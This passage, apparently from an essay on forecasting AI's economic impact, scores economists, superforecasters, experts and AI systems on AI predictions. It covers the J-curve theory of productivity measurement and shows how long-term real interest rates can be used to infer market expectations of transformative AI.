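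Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson turned this kind of story into a theory of measurement called the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain staff and redesign how it works. National accounts record the cost of this but mostly don't count the result as output, although they would count a new office building. Suppose an economy of 100 workers produces 100 units a year, and five of them then spend time redesigning the business.

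| | Recorded output | Unrecorded redesign | Recorded productivity growth | Growth if redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | | |
| During the redesign | 95 | 5 | −5% | 0% |
| Afterwards | 110 | 0 | +16% | +10% |

Recorded productivity dips and then rises too steeply, which gives the J shape. In the theory, statisticians also mismeasure total factor productivity (TFP) because they don't count the improved organisation, which is a kind of capital, as an input. They attribute its contribution to output to technology instead. Syverson says that for earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade, and the accumulated error in its level could exceed 10%.

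### Whether these theories predict the lag

David deserves some credit for prediction, because he urged patience about computers in 1990, several years before productivity accelerated. But his analogy with electricity gives a date only if someone chooses a starting point for computers. About forty years passed between Edison's power stations and the productivity surge of the 1920s. Forty years from the first commercial computers, in the early 1950s, is the early 1990s, which is close, but forty years from the first microprocessor, in 1971, is 2011, in the middle of a productivity slump.

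The J-curve is even more flexible. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed it when AI was improving fast and productivity was not. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, they noted that the error rate of image-recognition systems fell from over 30% in 2010 to less than 5% in 2016. They argued that the economy had benefited so little most likely because putting the technology to use takes time. However, a research brief by Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) gives other explanations for the slow productivity growth. The boom that ended in 2004 may have been a one-time gain from installing computers, or good ideas may have become harder to develop.

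Fast growth would support the J-curve theory, but slow growth wouldn't count against it, because the theory predicts slow growth at first, for an unspecified period. Syverson accepts that it is too early to know where AI is on the curve, and writes that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI was having no effect. That may be true, but it means a forecaster can't learn much from the theory alone.

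The bet is valuable because it removes this flexibility. Brynjolfsson committed in advance to a number and a decade, after fifteen years of slow productivity growth, and the number has held up so far. In an article that the Workhelix post quotes, he wrote that the 2025 data suggest the economy is moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". Measuring the hidden investment directly would be a stronger test. If the firms that spent the most on retraining and reorganisation later had the largest gains, that would be evidence that the J-curve explains the delay and doesn't just rename it. For now, the J-curve gives good reason not to conclude from weak productivity data that AI has failed, but it doesn't help much in predicting the year AI will succeed.

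### Technologists and futurists

Economists' record looks worse when it isn't compared with their critics' record. The engineers and futurists who make long-range predictions about technology also have a mixed record, and their accuracy depends heavily on the subject.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel to judge the list for a 2002 article in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, and the panel decided that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80% of the innovations in computers and communications had, but no more than half in any other field. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti later scored forecasts that various writers made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They found high accuracy overall, but accuracy again differed markedly between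 technologies that process information and those that have physical effects.

A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend on who scores the predictions. Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist known for bold predictions about AI, judged that 86% of the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book were correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong put the share at about half. They later judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 to be plainly false.

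These percentages can't be compared with economists' errors, because a list of inventions and a growth rate are different kinds of forecast. Few of the futurists' scores are compared with the score of a simple forecasting rule. "Computers will become smaller and cheaper" was an easy prediction in 1967, but it would count as much as a surprising prediction that came true. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and found that most old long-range forecasts were too vague or too poorly documented for anyone to judge how accurate such forecasting is.

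Still, technologists did best at predicting what computers would be able to do, which is a reason to trust their views on AI's capabilities more than their views on robots. Predicting an invention correctly is not evidence of knowing how much it will add to growth. A reader in 1967 who believed everything Kahn and Wiener wrote about computers would have had no reason to expect US productivity growth to nearly halve within seven years and stay low for two decades while the computers arrived.

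## Scoring economists and other forecasters on AI so far

Enough forecasts about AI have now come due to start scoring the forecasters. Most concern test results, company revenue or AI's first effects on the economy. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI, but those who expected little change in output and employment by 2026 have been right.

### How to score a probability

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and a group of subject experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups thought it very unlikely, so it isn't obvious how much better the experts did.

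Two formulas for scoring probability forecasts are in common use. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

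| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens | Brier score if not | Log score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% (subject experts) | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

The experts did slightly better by the Brier score and much better by the log score, because the log score depends on ratios and their probability was nearly four times as high. The log score also penalizes false certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score.

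Forecasters can't improve their expected result under either formula by misreporting what they think. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, their expected Brier score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the score is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

One event is little evidence about either group, since unlikely things sometimes happen. If the groups had given these same two probabilities to 100 unrelated events, the experts would have the better Brier score if at least six of the events happened, and the superforecasters would otherwise. With the log score, the experts would need only five.

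### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the experts came from fields relevant to threats to humanity's survival. The organisers didn't select these experts as economists, so the tournament can't show how well economists forecast AI.

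The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had known answers by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities each group gave to the results AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
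|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we score each row as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But the four rows aren't separate tests of judgement, because the same improvement in language models drove all of them, and one mistake about its pace was enough to produce four bad forecasts.

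Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

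The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Economists' ten-year productivity forecasts have a similar record, since extrapolation works until the trend changes. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because some of their errors cancelled out. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the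 no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run views deserve more trust, but the correlations between participants' scores and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The tournament's results so far don't support giving the superforecasters' views of the 2040s extra weight because of their scores, although people who forecast well over three years may still turn out to forecast well over thirty. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

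### A panel that includes economists

The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. The panel launched with 339 experts, including 68 economists, most of them professors. The other experts were computer scientists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The economists' forecasts look much like the other experts'. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on each question about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. At the 5% threshold it used, chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the comparisons share the same groups and questions. Experts do disagree with one another, but their profession is a poor guide to what they will forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white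 paper, attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty.

No published study yet compares economists' accuracy on AI with that of AI researchers or any other profession. The institute plans to score the panel's subgroups as questions resolve. If the groups' forecasts stay this close together, their scores will be close too, and may never show that one profession is more accurate.

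The first results suggest that the whole panel underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 its members forecast AI's best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years early, but the test had only 15 problems, so the 14% forecast amounts to solving about two. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

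The panel's forecasts of AI's "time horizon" also looked low within weeks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines this as the length of the longest software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when a new survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR listed a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and was only 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'.

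The same survey updated the panel's longer forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in May as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among members who had also answered the question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now give a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a combined 35% chance of something close to transformative AI by 2040. The superforecasters' combined chance is 31.5%.

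The panel's date for AGI needs more careful reading. The institute's headline gives a median of 2050. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, *if it does*, a 50% chance that it will come by 2050 and a 75% chance that it will come by 2065. The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That happens roughly halfway between those two dates, or around 2057. (This treats the panel's medians as the views of one person, so it is approximate.)

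The question was also about when most panel members will *agree* that AGI exists, which may be later than when it arrives. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed out that it had misdescribed a question about what others will conclude.

By the same arithmetic, the median expert gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, which is lower than the probability experts give to an impact on the scale of agriculture by 2040. Both forecasts can hold because the panel defines AGI strictly. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. AI could transform an economy while failing that test in a few occupations.

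### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Benjamin Todd (2026) makes the broadest comparison across groups in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared eighteen months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself. In his view, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, writing that what they expected within six months took between six and eighteen.

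| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: about 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
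| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI advances extremely quickly. It underestimated revenue, although many readers thought it far-fetched. Todd reports that overall progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts in his comparison. At that pace, developments the scenario places 18 months ahead would take 20 to 26 months.

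Todd's main figures mostly agree with other records. The panel's results match his account of the METR forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also puts the FrontierMath score at about 40% at the end of 2025. For the same date, Todd gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% and the institute gives 33%, but both are well above the forecasts.

He is also scoring his own forecasts, and he has an interest in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He does list his own errors. He attributes many of them to forecasting something between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress would last. He also treated a rise in test scores from 10% to 20% as a much larger step than a rise from 2% to 4%, although the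 two take about the same amount of progress.

Not all forecasts of AI progress have been too low. In a survey of predictions for the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a math test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasts were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also describes the combined forecasts for 2025 as about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. It adds that forecasters expected AI to become a bigger public issue than it did. Anyone could volunteer for the project's survey, and those who did probably follow AI closely.

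Company leaders look much worse in another set of graded forecasts. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and judged only one correct, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists and three predictions by company leaders: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

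The ledger selects the most prominent predictions, so its sample is small and unfavourable. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly too optimistic. Leaders' statements may therefore be a useful guide to what AI will do next but a poor guide to when. It is too early to score their boldest economic claims. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which will be hard to score even in 2030 because he said only that it "could" happen.

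Much of Todd's evidence reflects a single surprise, which is also the weakness of the tournament's four AI questions. The faster trend continued, so anyone who assumed it would did well on test after test. If progress had returned to its older pace, superforecasters would have looked best in the same exercise.

### Forecasts of mathematical discoveries

The largest error was about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Two months later, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, as AI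 Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded. A median of 2054 allows for some chance of a much earlier solution, but little chance of one within two years.

Other people gave probabilities for the same achievement, with different deadlines.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 | 0.86 | 2.66 |
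| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% during 2026 | 0.90 | 3.00 |

The last row comes from *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026). The panel's expert has by far the best score, but probably only because the deadline was 2040. An expert could have answered 60% for a solution by 2040 while thinking one in 2026 was almost impossible. Scores are comparable only when people forecast the same thing over the same period, and a forecaster can score well on a distant deadline despite a very large error in timing.

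AI researchers have also moved their AGI forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. They consider it an open question whether researchers were responding to evidence or following an old tendency to place AGI 15–25 years in the future. The 2023 median fits that tendency, at 24 years ahead, but the earlier median was more than 40 years ahead.

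### Effects on productivity and jobs

Forecasters did better at predicting AI's early effects on the economy. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Most other forecasters agreed, and so far they have been right.

Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, find that AI has had small effects on productivity so far, and that its effects on the labour market look small and mixed, with some signs of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The clearest effect is on prices. Data-centre construction has made memory chips more expensive, software prices have also risen, and these increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation. Higher inflation makes it harder to justify the lower interest rates that Kevin Warsh expected an AI boom to allow.

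In *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*, Kartik Athreya (2026), the New York Fed's director of research, also describes the effects on jobs and hiring as muted. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* goes further and calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

The main evidence on the other side is about young workers. A Stanford study found that entry-level employment was down 19% in fields affected by AI, according to an August headline in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Hiring by large technology companies fits that finding. People with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new hires at the top fifteen firms in both 2019 and 2023, but only about 7% by late 2025. Some members of the expert panel blamed AI for the low share, while others blamed the wider economy.

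AI can bring large savings on individual tasks but have only small effects on the whole economy, partly because firms have to reorganise first, as they did with electricity. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) also pointed out that work can get worse when people rely on AI for tasks it does badly.

We would expect small effects in 2026 whether AI is going to change the economy slowly or enormously after a delay. Arnon's task-based projection has AI adding 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025. If the contribution instead started at that level and doubled every year, it would still be only 0.02 percentage points in 2026.

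| Points added to annual productivity growth | 2025 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnon's projection | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.2 | Under 0.2 |
| Doubling every year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.3 | 10 |

The second row is an illustration, and a contribution this small may not keep doubling. But the two paths would be nearly impossible to tell apart today. Even in 2030 they differ by only 0.14 points, while the most accurate of the simple rules for predicting five years of productivity growth is off by 0.76 points on average. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably raise productivity substantially for many years, and that most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

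The early results help separate two reasons for expecting AI to have small economic effects. Some people doubted that AI would improve quickly, and they were wrong about that even if their economic forecasts were right. Others, including many of the economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues, thought firms would take a long time to use even very capable AI. Their explanation has held up better, because test scores and revenue rose faster than expected while productivity and employment barely moved. It could still prove wrong if adoption speeds up, and the share of work done with AI at the end of 2025 was already higher than most forecasters had predicted.

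### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now forecast short-run questions about as accurately as skilled people. Metaculus compares a team of its ten best-performing forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the people did better. The programs scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every program in the summer.

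Results varied by type of question. According to Metaculus, in the spring the programs beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. There were only 21 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so those two differences could easily change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench takes some questions from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems have an advantage on the data-series questions because they can look up and analyse a lot of data, and they matched superforecasters on those in May 2026. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on the other questions, according to the institute's *AI models have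 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

That result depends on answers the superforecasters gave for ForecastBench in 2024. They haven't answered its questions since, so the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same limitation among its caveats.

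Market questions also come with the current market price, and it is hard to do better than copying it. *The copier line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably did better.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he thinks it is now close. He used to consider human judgement essential, but now sees it partly as a substitute for research that people don't have time to do. He says an AI can do analysis in half an hour that would take him a week, and that the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

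Strong results on questions such as next quarter's car deliveries are little reason to trust an AI system's forecast of economic growth in the 2040s conditional on rapid AI progress. Such a forecast has a long horizon, depends on a condition and concerns AI. Few questions on ForecastBench have resolved, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that those are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. Like the best human forecasters, AI systems have underestimated AI progress, as their 5% for a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 shows.

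## Inferring AI timelines from the level of interest rates

People who buy thirty-year bonds also make a forecast, because the value of a future payment depends on how rich they will be when it arrives. Unlike most survey respondents, they lose money if they are wrong. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates are therefore the best existing outside check on predictions of transformative AI, which they defined as AI that raises growth to about 30% a year or causes human extinction. They concluded that bond prices did not reflect a high probability of either over the next thirty to fifty years.

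### From saving to interest rates

Someone who expects to be ten times as rich in fifteen years has little reason to give up a holiday now to be slightly richer then, and someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to save for that date unless they want to leave the money to others. If investors came to expect either outcome, they would save less and try to borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates to attract savings.

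In 2022, however, long-term real rates were low. The US thirty-year real rate was below zero in March and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. A buyer who holds that bond to maturity gets back about 30% of the purchasing power they paid.

Chow and his co-authors thought that either investors had used the available information well and transformative AI was unlikely to come soon, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit from their mistake. The theory linking growth to interest rates may also leave something out. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, because nobody can test whether prices are right without also testing a model of what the right prices would be.

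"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" uses interest rates rather than share prices because expecting either rapid growth or extinction should push rates up, while the effects on share prices are harder to predict.

### The formula

The academic version of the post, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, derives the link from standard models of saving. Its main parts combine into one formula:

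real rate = impatience + (risk aversion × expected growth) − (½ × risk aversion² × variance of growth) + annual risk of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, even if they will be equally rich and are sure to be alive. Chow and colleagues set it at 1% a year.

Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If it is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. In the forum post, σ stands for risk aversion, but in the paper it stands for the inverse. Growth here means growth in consumption per person.

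Uncertainty about growth lowers the real interest rate because people save more when they might turn out poorer than they expect. In ordinary times, with risk aversion of 1 and growth that typically varies by two percentage points, this takes only 0.02 percentage points off the rate. The risk of extinction raises the rate because lenders can spend the repayment only if they are alive. A 1% risk each year adds about one percentage point.

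With impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone knew that growth would be 30%, the real rate would be 31%. No real rate in the data that Chow and colleagues collected for the post was above 5%.

### A thirty-year bond

Suppose a bond makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $1,000 in thirty years. At a real yield of 3%, compounded continuously, it costs $407. Now suppose investors learn that growth will be 2% a year for ten years and 30% a year for the following twenty. Growth then averages 20.7% a year, so the yield rises to 21.7% and the price falls to $1.50.

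If investors think there is a 50% chance of this boom, the bond costs about $204, which is a yield of only 5.3%. The yield is much closer to the 3% they would get with no boom than to the 21.7% they would get with a certain one, because the bond's price is the average of the prices in those two cases. An extra $1,000 is worth far less to people in the boom than to people without it, so almost all of the bond's value comes from the 50% chance of no boom. The bond therefore keeps about half the price it would have if investors expected no boom.

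| Chance of 30% growth after year 10 | Price of the bond | Yield | Rise in yield (points) | Ceiling on the rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $407 | 3.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | $366 | 3.35% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 20% | $326 | 3.74% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 50% | $204 | 5.30% | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 90% | $42 | 10.57% | 7.57 | 7.68 |
| 100% | $1.50 | 21.67% | 18.67 | None |

The ceiling comes from imagining a boom so large that the bond would be worth nothing in it. If the chance of the boom is *p*, the bond still keeps a share 1 − *p* of its ordinary price. A thirty-year yield is minus the natural logarithm of the price (as a fraction of the final payment), divided by 30, so the yield can't rise by more than:

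−ln(1 − *p*) / 30

A 10% chance of the boom therefore can't raise the yield by more than 0.35 percentage points, however fast the economy would grow. Raising the chance from 10% to 20% adds only 0.39 points, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 11. Two forecasters who put the chance at 2% and 30% disagree greatly, but the yields that match their views are only 1.1 points apart.

Extinction raises the yield by exactly the ceiling, because a bond is worth nothing to an investor who has died. It is therefore impossible to tell from the yield whether investors expect a utopia or a catastrophe. The yield is also a poor guide to timing, since a 10% chance of the boom would raise it to 3.33% whether the boom started in year 10 or year 20. Comparing bonds of different lengths helps, because a ten-year bond pays out before either boom begins.

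Investors who confidently expected a moderate acceleration would move the yield more than investors who saw a small chance of explosive growth. If growth is 4.5%, the middle of Moll and Imas's range, for fifteen years and 2% for the next fifteen, the bond yields 4.25%. A 31% chance of the 30% boom would produce the same yield.

AI also affects yields only through its expected economic effects. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues thought even rapid AI progress would add only about a percentage point to growth. If bond investors agree, the prospect of AI will barely change yields, even if AGI is a few years away.

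### Where the large predicted rises come from

These small effects seem to conflict with the large ones in the forum post. Chow and colleagues took probabilities from Ajeya Cotra, who forecast transformative AI by comparing computers' power with the human brain's. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. In their model, the thirty-year real rate was 2.8% without AI and 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities. They then tried other timelines, and the middle column below shows what each implies for the whole thirty years.

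| Timeline | Chance of transformative AI within thirty years | Rise in the thirty-year real rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.1 |
| Cotra's, about 45% by 2043 | 63% | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 87.5% | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13 |

Each rise is slightly below the ceiling for the chance in the middle column. The two largest rises come from assuming that if AI has not arrived by the halfway date, it remains just as likely to arrive in each later year, which makes it almost certain over thirty years. If AI were instead equally likely to transform the economy by 2032 or stall for decades, the chance by 2032 would still be 50%, but the ceiling on the rise would be 2.3 points instead of 6.9.

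The post says markets are "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. That is fair if it means investors don't think transformative AI is nearly certain to arrive that soon. The level of interest rates doesn't show that they put the chance below 10%, or even below 20%.

The model's errors are as large as these differences. It predicted a real rate of 2.8% without AI, when the actual rate was 1.6%. That 1.2-point gap is as large as the effect of a 30% chance of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues call this overprediction a known issue with simple models and recommend looking at the predicted rise instead of the level, but we can observe only the level.

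### Whether growth has moved real rates before

If the theory is right, real rates should be higher when people expect faster growth. Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative relationship. Most had to estimate real rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary interest rates, and they usually guessed expected inflation from past inflation. The 2023 paper used inflation-linked bonds where they existed. For a larger sample, it used professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

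Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher in the sample with inflation-linked bonds, but only 0.2 points higher in the larger sample. Expected growth accounted for 21–27% of the variation in real rates in the smaller sample and 1% in the larger one. Chow and colleagues attribute the weaker relationship in the larger sample to imprecise measurement of inflation and default risk, especially in emerging economies, and acknowledge that many other factors affect real rates.

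The paper was revised in 2026. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, last updated July 2026) reports that the revised version still finds a positive cross-country relationship between medium-term real interest rates and both expected growth and the growth that followed.

The paper's estimates of how strongly expected growth affects real rates average about 0.5, half the risk aversion of 1 in the bond example. If the boom is certain, using 0.5 lowers the yield from 21.7% to 11.3%. But a 10% chance of the boom still adds about a third of a percentage point to the yield, because the ceiling on that increase doesn't depend on risk aversion.

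The long-run evidence covers very few independent periods. The US data on inflation-linked bonds begin in 1999, so by 2022 only four year-end readings could be compared with the following twenty years of growth, and those twenty-year periods almost entirely overlap. The sample also includes nothing like 30% growth, so an economist who uses it to predict the effect of an AI boom is extrapolating far beyond the data.

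There is less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues cite studies of how people behave when they expect longer or shorter lives. In Malawi, new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, and people responded by saving more and spending more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, those with more fear of nuclear war tended to save less, but that is only a correlation. These studies support the idea that people save less if they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how bond prices would react if everyone faced the same risk.

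### Real yields in 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal since the original post. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin said the US thirty-year real rate was 2.75% that morning, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range.

Inferring investors' expectations about AI from the yield requires an estimate of what the yield would have been without AI. The model predicts 2.8% without AI, and measured against that, the current yield shows no sign that investors expect anything unusual. If the baseline is instead the 1.6% yield at the end of 2022, the yield has risen by 1.15 points. If AI caused the whole rise, the increase would imply that investors see about a 29% chance of transformative AI within thirty years.

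The yield is strong evidence that investors don't give explosive growth a 50% chance, but almost no evidence about whether they give it a 10% chance or none. As a rough calculation, suppose our estimate of the yield without AI is 3%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A yield of 2.75% would then be 25 times as likely if investors saw no chance of explosive growth as if they saw a 50% chance, but only 1.2 times as likely as if they saw a 10% chance.

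Halperin says the yields mainly rule out extreme growth in the near future, and that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in them. He also thinks rapid acceleration is possible in the long run if AI comes close to automating all human labour.

### Public debt, central banks and other influences

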